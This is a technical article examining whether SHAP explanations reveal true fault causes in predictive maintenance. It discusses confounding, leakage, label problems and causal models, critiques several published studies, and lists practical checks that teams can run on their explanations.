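A model's test score does not reveal this problem. In *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), models relied heavily on a personnel variable that was correlated with the target only because of a third variable, size. They did well on test data but badly on what-if questions. When the researchers restricted an XGBoost model of energy to the inputs a causal graph permitted, it relied mainly on the two real causes.

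In maintenance, the job a machine is doing often affects both its sensor readings and its chance of a recorded fault. Suppose a plant's records of bearing faults come mostly from one fast production line. Fast machines vibrate more, so strong vibration would predict a fault in this plant even if the faults themselves caused little extra vibration. SHAP would correctly attribute the model's prediction to vibration, but a mechanic would reasonably mistake that for evidence of a damaged bearing.

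*Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* (2025) explains that changes in rotational speed can affect a vibration signal strongly enough to obscure the fault pattern. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) reports that a bearing classifier's performance collapsed on recordings made at 1,000 rpm, a speed missing from its training data. One suggested remedy is to cut the signal into windows of a fixed number of revolutions instead of seconds, so that a change of speed alters the inputs less.

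### Inputs that give away the answer

Leakage occurs when the training or test data contain information that would not be available for a real alarm. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) compiles reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. In one case, researchers predicted high blood pressure using a column that recorded whether the patient took drugs for it. A maintenance table has the same flaw if it includes a repair code or the hours of downtime, which somebody enters after the breakdown.

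SHAP will probably rank such a column near the top, correctly, because the model relies on it. This type of leakage is therefore relatively easy to catch if someone who knows when each column gets its value reads the ranking. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether an input is legitimate.

The milling study by Zhao and colleagues shows how hard this can be to judge from a published paper. Its discussion of the SHAP plot treats the heat-dissipation label as a feature with a strong positive contribution, and cites it as one reason for a single high-risk prediction. If the model was predicting overall failure, which includes every failure mode, this input identified about a third of the failures, and the explanation amounted to saying that the machine failed because it had a heat-dissipation failure.

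However, Zhao and colleagues never list the model's inputs or name its target, and their error figures don't fit a failure label. The largest error of their single decision tree was 4. A tree that averages labels of 0 and 1 can't be wrong by more than 1. The variance of the target gives a better clue, because it equals the mean squared error divided by $1 - R^2$, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the model accounts for. For the best model,

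$$\frac{0.896}{1-0.774} \approx 3.96$$

and the other seven models give almost the same figure. A label of 0 or 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, but air temperature, with a standard deviation of 2 K, has a variance of 4. The best $R^2$ of 0.774 is also the square of 0.88, the correlation between air and process temperature.

The models were therefore probably predicting air temperature, mainly from process temperature. That would explain why a hot process raised the output, a result that is hard to reconcile with the failure rules. It would also explain the contribution of the heat-dissipation label, since a heat-dissipation failure means the air is unusually warm for the process temperature. The SHAP values would then accurately explain a model that doesn't predict failure. The paper doesn't establish that anyone used a failure-mode label to predict failure, but its results don't support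 its conclusions about the causes of failure either.

### Recognizing the bearing instead of the fault

Leakage can also come from how researchers split recordings into training and test data. Every bearing has small peculiarities that affect its vibration. If both sets contain recordings of the same bearing, a model can score well by matching those peculiarities to the bearing's label.

Earlier studies found that scores fell sharply when the test used new bearings. But they had also removed those bearings from the training data, so the models might have done worse simply because they had fewer examples to learn from. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, ruled this out by keeping each trained model fixed and changing only the test recordings. They measured the chance that the model scores a recording with a given fault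 above one without it, averaged over the types of fault, so guessing gives 50%. With the raw vibration signal as input, the results on three public datasets were:

| Test recordings | Paderborn | Case Western Reserve | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 54% | 63% | 87% |
| Training bearings in a different state | 87% | 100% | 90% |
| Training bearings, repeated under the same conditions | 99% | – | – |
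| Later parts of the training recordings | 99% | 100% | 100% |

(The "different state" is a change of load or other operating conditions for the first two datasets and more severe damage for Ottawa.)

On the Paderborn data, the same model's performance rose from near chance to near perfect, although it had learned nothing more about faults. Testing under different operating conditions didn't prevent this, even though it looks like a strict test. Vieira and colleagues also examined 18 papers from 2025. Eight divided their recordings at random, nine divided them by condition, and one didn't specify the method. All 18 reported results above 94%.

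These experiments used a neural network and did not compute SHAP values, but a simulation in the same paper shows how SHAP values would be affected. Each simulated bearing had three columns that indicated a fault and one that identified the bearing. No method could exceed 90.3% accuracy using the fault columns alone, but a logistic regression that also used the identifying column exceeded this limit when the test included bearings from its training data.

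This model is linear, so a feature's marginal SHAP value grows in proportion to its distance from the background average. With 24 training bearings, half of them faulty, a bearing's own identity column has a value of about 8, compared with an average of 0.3. A fault column on a faulty bearing has a value of about 1.5, compared with an average of 0.75. If the coefficients were equal, the identity column's SHAP value would be about ten times that of any one fault column.

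In real data, a bearing's peculiarities are spread over the same vibration measures that engineers use for diagnosis, not recorded in a separate "identity" column. A SHAP plot could therefore list plausible frequencies even if the model was recognizing individual bearings. A high score on the bearings used in training would then seem to confirm the explanation.

A small decision tree can memorize far less than a boosted model with hundreds of trees. In the simulation, a tree with only three levels of tests beat the logistic regression on new bearings once there were four or more training bearings. More varied training data helped on all three real datasets, even when Vieira and colleagues kept the amount of training the same, because a model can't easily memorize many different bearings.

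The safest way to divide the data is to keep all the records of one bearing, or one machine, on the same side. *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (Poland, Ravi and Helian, 2026) divided 72 production machines this way, with 43 for training, 14 for tuning and 15 for the test. Its neural network was 82% accurate at predicting whether a machine would fail within 30 days, while always answering "no failure" would have been 73% accurate. This result is a much better guide to how a model would do on a new machine of the same kind than the near-perfect scores in the bearing papers, though it is far less impressive.

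### Symptoms recorded after the damage began

A damaged bearing runs hot, vibrates and makes the motor draw more current. A model trained on these readings can raise a useful alarm, and SHAP can correctly attribute the alarm to all three, but none of them damaged the bearing. A technician who fits a softer mount to reduce the vibration might silence the alarm and leave the bearing to fail.

Symptoms still help with diagnosis. A mechanic can use vibration at the frequency of the outer ring to decide which part to inspect. But the vibration doesn't show whether the ring wore out because of poor lubrication, a misaligned shaft or ordinary age, so a replacement bearing may soon fail in the same way.

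The timing of the records determines how much of an explanation consists of symptoms. Often nobody knows when the damage began. For one of the wind farms in *CARE to Compare* (2024), a public dataset for anomaly detection, the fault logbook gave a single time for each fault, so the researchers marked the preceding 14 days as faulty to keep abnormal behaviour out of the data for normal operation. The "faulty" examples used to train a classifier on such labels could include healthy days as well as days with advanced damage. The advanced cases are the easiest to recognize, so the explanations would tend to describe a machine that is already breaking down.

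Records made after the failure are even worse. A broken machine stands still, so a model trained on these records may learn that zero speed and zero torque predict failure. Poland and colleagues avoided this by using only readings from before the prediction and leaving out everything between a failure and the return to normal operation. AI4I can't be used to study this problem because each record gives the readings and the failure at the same moment.

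The operator's decision to slow the overheating machine is also a kind of symptom, since it follows from the fault. Controllers respond in the same way, but much faster. If a controller keeps the pressure normal by opening a valve as a pump wears out, the valve position becomes the best predictor of failure.

### Labels that record a replacement

Workshops usually know when they replaced a part but may not know when it would have failed. Suppose a plant replaces its coolant pumps after 5,000 hours, whatever their condition, and its database counts each replacement as a failure. A model trained on this data will learn that pumps fail at close to 5,000 hours. Hours in service then gets a large SHAP value, which is faithful to the model but reflects the plant's maintenance policy.

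Leaving out the pumps that still worked creates a different error. Suppose one of ten pumps fails at 2,000 hours, another fails at 4,000, and the plant replaces the other eight at 5,000. The two failures have an average life of 3,000 hours, although nine of the ten pumps lasted longer than that. Counting all ten as failures gives 4,600 hours, which is still too low because the eight would have kept running. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) warns against both shortcuts. *Data Driven Block Replacement Scheduling* (2026) adds that estimates based only on observed failures lead plants to replace machines too often. Survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last, avoids both errors by recording that each of the eight lasted "at least 5,000 hours".

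Preventive repairs can also distort labels in the other direction. If a crew repairs the pump in time after a correct alarm, no breakdown follows. A database that counts only breakdowns will then label the warning signs as healthy, and a model retrained on those labels may learn to ignore them.

Even the reason for a repair is often uncertain. Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026), in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, studied 16,316 work orders, nearly all for wind turbines. They had selected orders marked "corrective" or "predictive", but the technicians' notes showed that some were for routine servicing, inspections, resets or upgrades. One "corrective" order described inspecting pipes and removing corrosion. They used a language model to propose better labels from the notes. In a check of 800 records, 87% of the maintenance types were approved, but only 78% of the results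 for failure modes. They also note that a work order documents an intervention, so other evidence, such as alarm logs, is needed to establish that a failure occurred.

Poland and colleagues applied a similar principle, accepting a failure only if at least two of three sources supported it: the operator's log, the machine controller's fault codes and the maintenance records. A team that can't check its whole history this way could still check the alarms it wants to explain. A better model or SHAP method won't correct wrong labels.

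### Giving the model the failure mechanisms

Some researchers try to avoid these problems by building the causes into the model. The benchmark by Dhande and colleagues, all of whom work at the company Causify AI, includes a causal model of the AI4I data. It has a separate equation for each of four failure mechanisms:

| Mechanism | What its equation can use |
|---|---|
| Tool wear | Tool wear only |
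| Heat dissipation | Temperature difference, speed, and the product of the two |
| Power | Torque times speed, and the square of that figure |
| Overstrain | Tool wear times torque, and product quality |

The square lets both too little and too much power raise the risk. Each equation gives a probability, and the model combines them on the assumption that a machine survives only if it survives all four mechanisms:

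$$p = 1-(1-p_{\text{wear}})(1-p_{\text{heat}})(1-p_{\text{power}})(1-p_{\text{strain}})$$

Dhande and colleagues left out the random failures and trained the model only on whether a machine had failed. The explanation for an alarm is the mechanism with the highest probability. In one test split, the model detected all 25 heat-dissipation, 15 power and 22 overstrain failures, and the explanation gave the right mechanism for each. The model detected only three of the seven tool-wear failures, and the explanation was correct for one of them, partly because whether a worn tool fails or gets replaced is random in the dataset.

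The causal model was not the best at raising alarms. The savings below are relative to repairing machines only after they fail, averaged over five splits with 66 failures each:

| Model | Savings | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 70.8% | 2 | 207 |
| Causal model | 66.4% | 6 | 193 |
| Single decision tree | 65.0% | 6 | 229 |

The causal model's advantage is its diagnosis, and much of that comes from information that few plants could supply. Its equations contain the temperature difference, the power, and wear multiplied by torque, the same quantities that the dataset's creator used to generate the failures. The levels at which these quantities become dangerous had to be estimated, but the choice of quantities was already made. The forest apparently had only the individual readings and the product quality.

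The benchmark doesn't measure how much difference this help made. Dhande and colleagues could have tested this by giving the forest the same computed columns, or by removing one mechanism from the causal model to see how it explained the failures left over. They also didn't compare the causal model's diagnoses with SHAP values, or with the simplest alternative, checking each of the forest's alarms against the known rules. The perfect scores cover only real failures, but the model would also assign a mechanism to each of its 193 or so false alarms.

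The same equations could lead to the original mistake in the plant with the weak coolant pump. The heat-dissipation equation has a term for speed but none for the pump, so fitting it to the plant's records would make low speed look dangerous. The model might correctly detect overheating, but an engineer who used its equation to choose a remedy would still raise the speed.

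## How well SHAP finds the cause when the cause is known

The weak coolant pump was an invented case, so the cause was certain. To test SHAP on a real or simulated machine, researchers need cases where they know the cause without relying on the model. They can program a fault into a simulation, change a setting on purpose, or act on an explanation and see whether the machine improves. Some studies that do this still test only whether SHAP describes the model.

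### Changed settings in a database

In *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning*, Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues (2020) studied whether SHAP could explain why a computing job takes unusually long. They used an existing dataset in which 11,252 database queries had each run under different settings for available memory, index type, and how the database reads pages from disk. They trained a random forest of 200 trees to predict the logarithm of the running time.

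The main test used two runs of the same query that differed in only one setting, with one run treated as normal and the other as the anomaly. It computed SHAP attributions for both predictions and subtracted one set from the other. An explanation counted as correct if the altered setting showed the largest difference. A second test changed a setting in the record without rerunning the query.

They compared SHAP with TreeInterpreter, which follows a record down each tree and credits each test with the change in the average prediction at that point. Like the `approximate` option in the SHAP library, TreeInterpreter uses only the tree's own order of tests.

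| Test | SHAP: ranked first | TreeInterpreter: ranked first | SHAP: in top three | TreeInterpreter: in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two recorded runs | 64% | 76% | 88% | 96% |
| One altered record | 61% | 82% | 86% | 97% |

SHAP was also about 60 times slower, taking 3.44 seconds per record against 0.058 for TreeInterpreter. Sharma and colleagues conclude that SHAP's consistency guarantee, which TreeInterpreter lacks, did not improve the explanations. There was little reason to expect an improvement, because the guarantee concerns one input in two different models, while this test compares two records in the same model.

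The subtraction probably accounts for many of SHAP's errors. Take the heat-dissipation rule with the earlier rates for independent conditions, and compare the alarm with a record that has the same temperatures but a normal speed. Only the speed has changed, and the score has gone from 0 to 1:

| Method | Credit for the temperature difference (unchanged) | Credit for speed (changed) |
|---|---|---|
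| Subtracting SHAP values | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Subtracting TreeInterpreter values, speed tested last | 0 | 1.00 |
| Subtracting TreeInterpreter values, speed tested first | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| SHAP with the normal record as the background | 0 | 1.00 |

Subtracting SHAP values gives 40% of the credit to an input that didn't change, because a small temperature difference counts for more when the speed is also low. TreeInterpreter does better or much worse, depending on the order in which the tree tests the inputs. Its good results would make sense if the trees tended to test the system settings after the properties of the query. This would also fit the one comparison in the altered-record test where TreeInterpreter didn't come out ahead, the top-ranked result for the index type. The index type may affect the running time most, in which case the trees would tend to test it earlier.

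The last row of the table shows a simpler way to use SHAP, with the normal run as the only background record. Whenever the two predictions differ, marginal SHAP then attributes the whole difference to the changed setting, so it would have scored 100% on those pairs. That score would have meant little, because no explanation method is needed when two records differ in only one column.

Sharma and colleagues also argue that TreeInterpreter's rankings are more significant because its attributions are more spread out. A wide spread makes a ranking clearer but not more accurate, since a method that gave all the credit to the wrong input would also have a very wide spread.

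Neither test checks the forest's predictions against the measured running times. If less memory made no real difference to a query but the forest predicted that it would, memory would still be the "correct" answer. The study is therefore mainly evidence about whether each method can trace a change in the forest's output to a change in its input.

Engineers rarely have a normal machine record that matches the alarm in every column but one. The nearest substitute is a set of healthy records from a similar state. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares two ways of choosing them. Stretches of normal data picked at random from any operating state produced scattered attributions with several false positives. Stretches that resembled the current one on its non-anomalous sensors produced cleaner attributions that singled out the faulty sensor.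 This supports choosing background data from a similar operating state, but the evidence is a pair of heatmaps. The method also requires knowing which sensors are behaving normally before the diagnosis begins, which is hard when a fault disturbs most of them.

### A designed experiment in injection moulding

In *Explainable AI for Correct Root Cause Analysis of Product Quality*, Muaz, Sajid and colleagues (2025) experimented on a real machine that presses molten plastic into a mould. They varied six settings: injection speed, cooling time, mould temperature, melt temperature, packing pressure and packing time. Packing is the phase in which the machine keeps pressing plastic into the filled mould. They made 20 products with each of 77 combinations of settings and weighed all 1,540.

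They planned the combinations so that no two settings were correlated. In 64 of them, all six settings differed from their middle values. Another 12 changed one setting to its lowest or highest value and kept the other five in the middle. The last kept all six in the middle. The 12 single changes provide the known causes. For example, if only the melt temperature has changed and the product has the wrong weight, the melt temperature is responsible.

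Muaz and colleagues trained a random forest and a small neural network to predict the weight. They explained both models with a general-purpose version of SHAP instead of Tree SHAP. For comparison, they used individual conditional expectation (ICE), which varies one setting across its range for a given product and records how much the prediction changes.

SHAP ranked the changed setting first in every case except cooling time in the random forest. ICE ranked packing time first for every product, whichever setting had changed. The pattern was similar when the forest was trained on the product's flatness instead of its weight. The paper shows the results as curves and does not report a hit rate.

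They attribute the difference to interactions between settings, which exist in these data. Raising the packing pressure from 347 to 453 bar added 0.12 g to the predicted weight at a melt temperature of 220 °C, but only 0.05 g at 247 °C. However, ICE would fail this test even without interactions. Suppose the weight is a sum of separate effects, in which packing time can move it by up to 0.2 g either way and melt temperature by up to 0.1 g. A product made at the highest melt temperature, with every other setting in the middle of its range, gets a SHAP value of 0.1 g in size for melt temperature and zero for packing time. ICE ranks packing time higher because it measures how much each setting could change the weight, regardless of the setting's current value.

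SHAP is better for finding out what is unusual about a product, while ICE may be better for choosing which setting to adjust. Muaz and colleagues accept that tuning the packing time isn't wrong if the only aim is to correct the weight, but they object that it could spoil some other property of the product.

The test was also about as favourable to SHAP as a real machine allows. The settings were independent, so correlations between them could not distort the SHAP values. Only one setting was wrong at a time, and the change was large. According to the values listed for the experiment, these single changes went almost three times as far from the middle as the changes in the 64 combined runs. Every cause also had its own column in the data. A worn valve or a damp batch of plastic would not have had one, so SHAP would have attributed its effect to other columns.

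Both models predicted the weight with average errors below 0.05%. But the random split put products from the same 77 combinations of settings in both the training and the test data. The small errors therefore show that the machine makes products of consistent weight at the same settings, and that the models learned the weight each combination produces. The test did not measure how well the models, or their explanations, would perform at new settings.

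### Simulated faults in a rolling mill

A simulation can include faults that would be expensive to create on purpose. *Assessment of Explainable Anomaly Detection for Monitoring of Cold Rolling Process* (Jakubowski, Stanisz and colleagues, 2024) simulated a mill that thins steel strip in four successive pairs of rollers, called stands. Equations for the rolling process generated 20,000 records with 42 variables, such as forces, torques, speeds and motor currents. About 3% of the records contained one of four anomalies: extra friction at the rollers, a less efficient bearing, a less efficient motor, or an abnormal plan for reducing the thickness.

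They trained eight detectors and explained each of them in six ways. Two of the six used KernelSHAP, with 100 or 20 background samples. Two used LIME, which fits a simple model to the detector's behaviour around one record. The other two searched for a similar record that the detector would consider normal. SHAP came out best overall on four measures:

| Measure | What it checks | Does it use the true fault? |
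|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the attributions predict how the score changes when 20 of the 42 readings are replaced by typical ones | No |
| Stability | Whether similar records get similar explanations | No |
| Compactness | Whether a few inputs have most of the credit | No |
| Computing time | How long one explanation takes | No |

None of these measures tests whether the explanation identifies the cause. Faithfulness and stability describe the link between the explanation and the detector, and the other two describe how convenient the explanation is. The faithfulness test also favors KernelSHAP, which calculates its values by fitting a sum of attributions to the scores of records altered in much the same way as in the test.

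An explanation can be faithful to a model's score without helping to diagnose the fault. The isolation forest detected 44 of the 47 abnormal reduction plans, but only four of the 35 bearing faults and none of the 37 motor faults. Jakubowski and colleagues explained its scores for all the anomalous records, and SHAP was again the most faithful method. For the motor faults, SHAP's explanations correctly describe scores that did not indicate a fault.

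Jakubowski and colleagues do connect the explanations to a cause once, when they point out that motor faults affect only one variable. SHAP's explanations were more compact for the motor faults that the neural-network detectors flagged. But the compactness score doesn't depend on which variable gets the credit, so an explanation that gave all of it to the wrong stand's motor current would score just as well.

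The program that simulated each anomaly also set its type and the stand it affected, so counting how often SHAP ranked the affected motor's current first would have measured diagnosis directly. Frye and colleagues made such a count in their isolation-forest test, though on much simpler data.

### A field experiment in a semiconductor plant

In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) used SHAP to decide what a plant should change, then measured the result. The plant, run by Hitachi ABB Power Grids in Lenzburg, Switzerland, makes transistor chips for high-power equipment. A batch of 25 silicon wafers goes through 200 processes, then the plant cuts each wafer into 62 chips and tests them. The yield is the share of chips that pass.

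The data covered 1,197 past batches with 3,614 measurements each. To keep the real yields secret, the company rescaled them so that the worst batch had 0 and the best had 100. The average was 82.1.

Senoner and colleagues trained a boosted-tree model to predict a batch's yield. On 240 batches not used for training, its average error was 6.2 units, against 9.1 for always predicting the average yield. Its squared errors imply that it left a little over half of the variation in yield unexplained.

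They computed Tree SHAP values, averaged the absolute value for each measurement, and added up the averages within each process. The two processes that stood out were process 25, which implants impurities to change the silicon's conductivity, with a total of 4.18, and process 166, which etches material away, with 2.30. For 159 of the 200 processes, the total was below 0.1.

The plant couldn't adjust the measurements in these two processes directly. Its engineers suggested that they depended on which machine did the work, so the researchers added up each batch's SHAP values for the process and averaged them by machine:

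| Process | Machine | Average SHAP total |
|---|---|---|
| Implantation | QI613 | −13.4 |
| Implantation | QI614 | −11.4 |
| Implantation | QI615 | +2.4 |
| Etching | QP211 | −0.9 |
| Etching | QP212 | +1.6 |
| Etching | QP232 | −12.5 |
| Etching | QP233 | −13.5 |

The recommendation was to use machines QI615 and QP212. Among the 240 batches kept out of training, those that went through both had a yield 22.7 units higher than the rest. This comparison could still mislead, as in the case of the slowed machines with weak pumps. If the plant tended to send difficult batches to certain machines, those machines would look harmful even if they weren't.

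An experiment removed this doubt. The plant divided a new batch of 24 wafers into four groups of six, or 372 chips per group, and treated them identically except in the two processes:

| Group | Implantation | Etching | Yield (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (control) | QI613 | QP233 | 38.2 |
| 2 | QI615 | QP233 | 50.6 |
| 3 | QI613 | QP212 | 85.7 |
| 4 | QI615 | QP212 | 86.0 |

Changing the etching machine alone gained 47.5 units, and then changing the implantation machine added only 0.3. SHAP had ranked implantation first. Senoner and colleagues give a good explanation for this ranking: the poor implantation machines had processed more of the past batches than the poor etching machines, so implantation contributed more to the variation across all batches.

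It doesn't explain the averages for individual machines, though. Based on those averages, the implantation change should have gained 15.8 units and the etching change 15.1, but the experiment gave 12.4 and 47.5. SHAP identified the right machines but greatly underestimated the etching effect, at least in this batch.

The sizes are uncertain anyway, because each group had only six wafers and the paper doesn't report how much the wafers within a group varied. The separate gains of 12.4 and 47.5 also add up to 59.9, more than the 47.8 gained from making both changes. Senoner and colleagues mention that a damaged chip can't be restored, which does stop the effects from adding up. But if each poor machine simply ruined some of the chips, making both changes would gain at least as much as the separate gains combined, because it would also save the chips that both machines would have ruined. So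 either the two machines did extra damage in combination, or the groups differed partly by chance.

### Where 21.7% and "more than half" come from

The headline result, a 21.7% reduction in yield loss (the share of chips that fail), compares group 4 with the average past batch, not with the control group. On the rescaled yields, the average batch was 17.9 units below the best past batch and group 4 was 14.0 below, a reduction of about 22%. The company calculated 21.7% from the real yields, and the two percentages would be this close only if the best past batch had almost no loss.

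| Comparison | Reduction in yield loss |
|---|---|
| Group 4 with the average past batch | 21.7% |
| Group 4 with the control group | About 77% (from the rescaled yields) |
| Later change to a different chip, after with before | 51.3% |

The control group is a poor baseline for estimating what the plant stood to gain, because it used one of the worst machines at each of the two steps, and most past batches had not gone through those machines. A process's SHAP values average roughly zero over the past batches, so the values for the three implantation machines suggest that only about one batch in six went through the two poor ones.

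The 21.7% is more realistic, but it is weaker evidence. About half of all past batches had a yield above 85.5, so group 4's 86.0 was close to an ordinary batch's yield. The average was lower because a minority of batches had very low yields. If the recommended machines prevent those bad batches, the average yield will rise, but one good group of wafers can't show that. The gap between 38.2 and 86.0 within one batch is the convincing part of the experiment.

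The university's announcement, the ETH Board's *Improving quality through artificial intelligence*, first says that defective products fell by over 50% "in one experiment", but later attributes this reduction to "another product variant", for which the company used the method afterwards. The table lists this reduction as 51.3%. In the experiment itself, the announcement says, the control group's error rate was four times higher than that of the group made according to the recommendations. This agrees with the rescaled yields, where the losses are 61.8 and 14.0.

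In the later case, SHAP again pointed to two processes, both etching steps, and the engineers changed each one. The company compared chips made from February to June 2020 with those made in July and August. The plant makes thousands of chips a day, so chance differences between chips can't explain such a large improvement. But there was no control group, so anything else that changed around July 2020 could have contributed. The company had also chosen this product because its yield was low, and yield that is unusually low may recover somewhat by itself.

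### What a successful change proves

The experiment established that changing machines raised the yield of that batch, and it showed that SHAP values can lead engineers to a real problem among 200 processes. This is the strongest evidence from the studies covered here because neither conclusion depends on the model being right about anything else.

The experiment didn't establish why the poor machines were poor, because it replaced the whole machine and so changed everything that differed between the machines, measured or not. SHAP gave credit to measurements such as those in process 25, where one parameter had a correlation of 0.54 with the yield, but the experiment didn't change any of these measurements separately. They may have been proxies that only identified the machine.

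After seeing the results, the plant's experts suggested that the two poor implantation machines shed particles that ruin chips, and that the loading mechanism on one type of etching machine scratches the wafers at four positions. Both explanations are plausible, and scratches at fixed positions should be easy to confirm by looking. But an explanation found afterwards supports SHAP less than one SHAP had pointed to beforehand, because experienced engineers can usually think of some reason why a machine performs badly.

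The study also didn't test the ranking as a whole. The company agreed to try only the two most promising changes, and both helped. Nobody changed machines at a process that SHAP ranked low, so the study can't show whether SHAP missed other causes or how often its suggestions are wrong. Senoner and colleagues point out that SHAP would certainly miss a cause that never varies in the data. If an oven always runs at the same wrong temperature, no model can connect that temperature to the defects.

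The result also does not show that the plant needed SHAP. The researchers tried a linear model, which kept a single measurement from the implantation process and missed etching. A single decision tree failed to identify QP233 as harmful. A random forest explained with SHAP led to the same two machines as the boosted trees. These comparisons favour large tree models over simpler ones, but they leave out a much plainer method, listing the average yield of the batches that went through each machine. That list might have been enough, because the difference at the etching step was so large.

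A successful repair is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A crew could read SHAP values for the wrong class or the wrong model and still fix the machine, if the list of features happened to include the faulty part.

### Simulations, designed experiments and field changes

The designs differ in how they establish the cause and in which mistakes they can reveal.

| Design | How the cause is known | Main advantage | Main gap |
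|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated faults (rolling mill) | The program puts the fault there | Thousands of cases, so researchers can count every hit and miss | Contains only the faults and links that someone programmed |
| Designed experiment (injection moulding) | The researchers change one setting and hold the others | Real machine with a clear cause | Changes recorded settings, while real faults often have no column |
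| Field change (semiconductor plant) | The output improves when the plant acts | Real production and a real decision | Few cases, usually only the top suggestions |

The database study falls between the first two rows. The settings really did change, but the score depended only on the forest's predictions.

In designed experiments, researchers vary the settings independently to separate their effects, which removes the correlations between sensors that cause the most problems for SHAP. A good result on such data therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary production. A simulation can include these correlations, but only if the programmer knows about them. Field data contain them all, but nobody knows the true cause until someone intervenes.

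In a fourth design, often used in bearing research, researchers damage the part on purpose in a laboratory, which gives a real signal from a known fault. But a groove cut by a tool differs from gradual wear, which changes over months and may affect several parts at once. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) used three datasets of this kind and leaves naturally worn bearings to future work.

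None of these studies follows a single alarm from its explanation to the repair, which is the most important gap for maintenance. The semiconductor experiment came closest, but it used SHAP values averaged over many batches to make one lasting change. A crew responding to one alarm has only one set of SHAP values, from a machine that may be healthy, and often has to act the same day. To show that SHAP helps such crews, a study would need to follow many alarms, including false ones, and record what the crew found each time.

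## Checks that need only the model and its data

Until a study follows individual alarms from explanation to repair, maintenance teams have to test explanations themselves. The six tests below need only the model and its data. Three use the existing model, and three require retraining, which is usually quick for tree models. An explanation can pass all six and still give the wrong cause, because none of the tests involves inspecting the machine.

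### 1. Add up the values

An alarm's SHAP values and the background average should add up to the model's score, except for rounding. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of network-intrusion detectors, reports testing this on 50 records with 39 inputs each. For XGBoost, the largest difference was about 0.000004 in log-odds. The first attempt had compared the totals with probabilities, which isn't a valid test for XGBoost.

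A larger difference often comes from using the wrong scale, reading the values for "no failure" instead of "failure", or building the explainer from an older version of the model. Very deep trees can also cause one. In the *QuadraSHAP* (2026) benchmark, the SHAP library's totals were off by about a billion for trees 100 levels deep. Wettenstein and colleagues trace such errors to the standard algorithm's last step, which adds and subtracts very large numbers that nearly cancel, so rounding errors dominate the result. Boosted trees are usually far too shallow for this problem, but a forest grown without a depth limit is worth checking.

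Passing the additivity check shows that the SHAP values sum to the correct total, but little else. Swapping the names of two sensors wouldn't change that total. For the heat-dissipation rule with correlated conditions, the path-dependent and marginal variants gave three different pairs of values, yet every pair adds up to 0.92. The team should therefore record the SHAP variant, output scale and background data with every explanation.

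### 2. Change the background

One check is to recompute the SHAP values with several random background sets of the same size, drawn from the same pool of records. If the top-ranked sensors change, either the sets are too small or the values are too close together for their order to mean much.

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same predictions five times, drawing a new sample of 100 background records each time. In one case, a neural network gave a loan applicant a 94% chance of being a bad risk. One run ranked credit amount, existing loans and loan length as the top three reasons, while another ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. On a larger credit dataset with ten inputs, two runs for the same type of network ranked different inputs first 43% of the time.

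Those are among the worst results, and they come from a neural network. For a single decision tree on the larger dataset, a random background of 100 records gave the same top three as the full training set in 94% of comparisons. Hwang and colleagues used general-purpose versions of SHAP, which can add sampling errors. But with only ten inputs, the software could evaluate every group of inputs, so the differences there come from the background, and marginal Tree SHAP would have the same problem.

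For the neural network, increasing the number of background records from 100 to 1,600 reduced the share of pairs with different top three features from 49% to 19%. A common shortcut is to summarize the training data as 100 cluster centres. This makes repeated runs agree, but the result can still be wrong. For the decision tree, the top three features computed with cluster centres differed from those computed with the full training set in 89% of comparisons. A team should compare at least a few explanations with ones computed from the full background.

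Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting each input's range of values and how often it reached the top three. They define the "stable core" as the inputs that reached the top three in at least four of five runs. The loan applicant's explanation had no stable core, while the median applicant's had a stable core of three inputs.

Changing the pool of records, by contrast, changes the question, as it did when the milling alarm was compared with healthy machines in cooler air and in equally warm air. A different result is then no evidence against the explanation, but the team has to say which comparison it made. Agreement between backgrounds doesn't prove that the values are sound either, because every background may create the same impossible combinations of readings.

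How a plant rounds its readings can also change the SHAP values. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest to predict high incomes, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band without retraining the forest. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for 0.8% to 5.8% of 120 people. But for 45% to 94% of them, the SHAP value of age changed substantially while the class stayed the same.

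"Large" here means larger than 95% of the differences that came from rerunning the explainer on the original ages, which were typically 0.03 percentage points. With three age bands of equal width, the typical change was 2.2 points, which could matter. With ten bands holding equal numbers of people, it was only 0.09 points. The top three inputs typically stayed the same throughout. The study is therefore a good reason not to rely on the exact size of a SHAP value when the inputs are coarse, but it's weak evidence that rounding would lead a mechanic to check the wrong sensor.

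### 3. Retrain the model

One check is to retrain the model with other random seeds and on other periods, confirm that the new models are about as accurate, and compare the sensors that rank highest in the SHAP explanations of the same alarms. Changing the seed isn't always enough, because XGBoost normally produces the same trees with a new seed if it uses every record and every input for each tree. Leaving out a different tenth of the machines each time is a better test.

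Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained each of their models 100 times on different splits of the data to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air or by surface. They computed SHAP values for the first 20 runs and compared the top five inputs in all 190 pairs of those runs, dividing the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one. Identical lists score 1, and lists that differ by one input score 0.67. The average was 0.80 for boosted trees, 0.76 for a random forest and 0.38 for a small neural network. The tree models looked less stable when all 47 inputs were ranked, because the many unimportant inputs kept changing places, but only the top of the list matters for an alarm.

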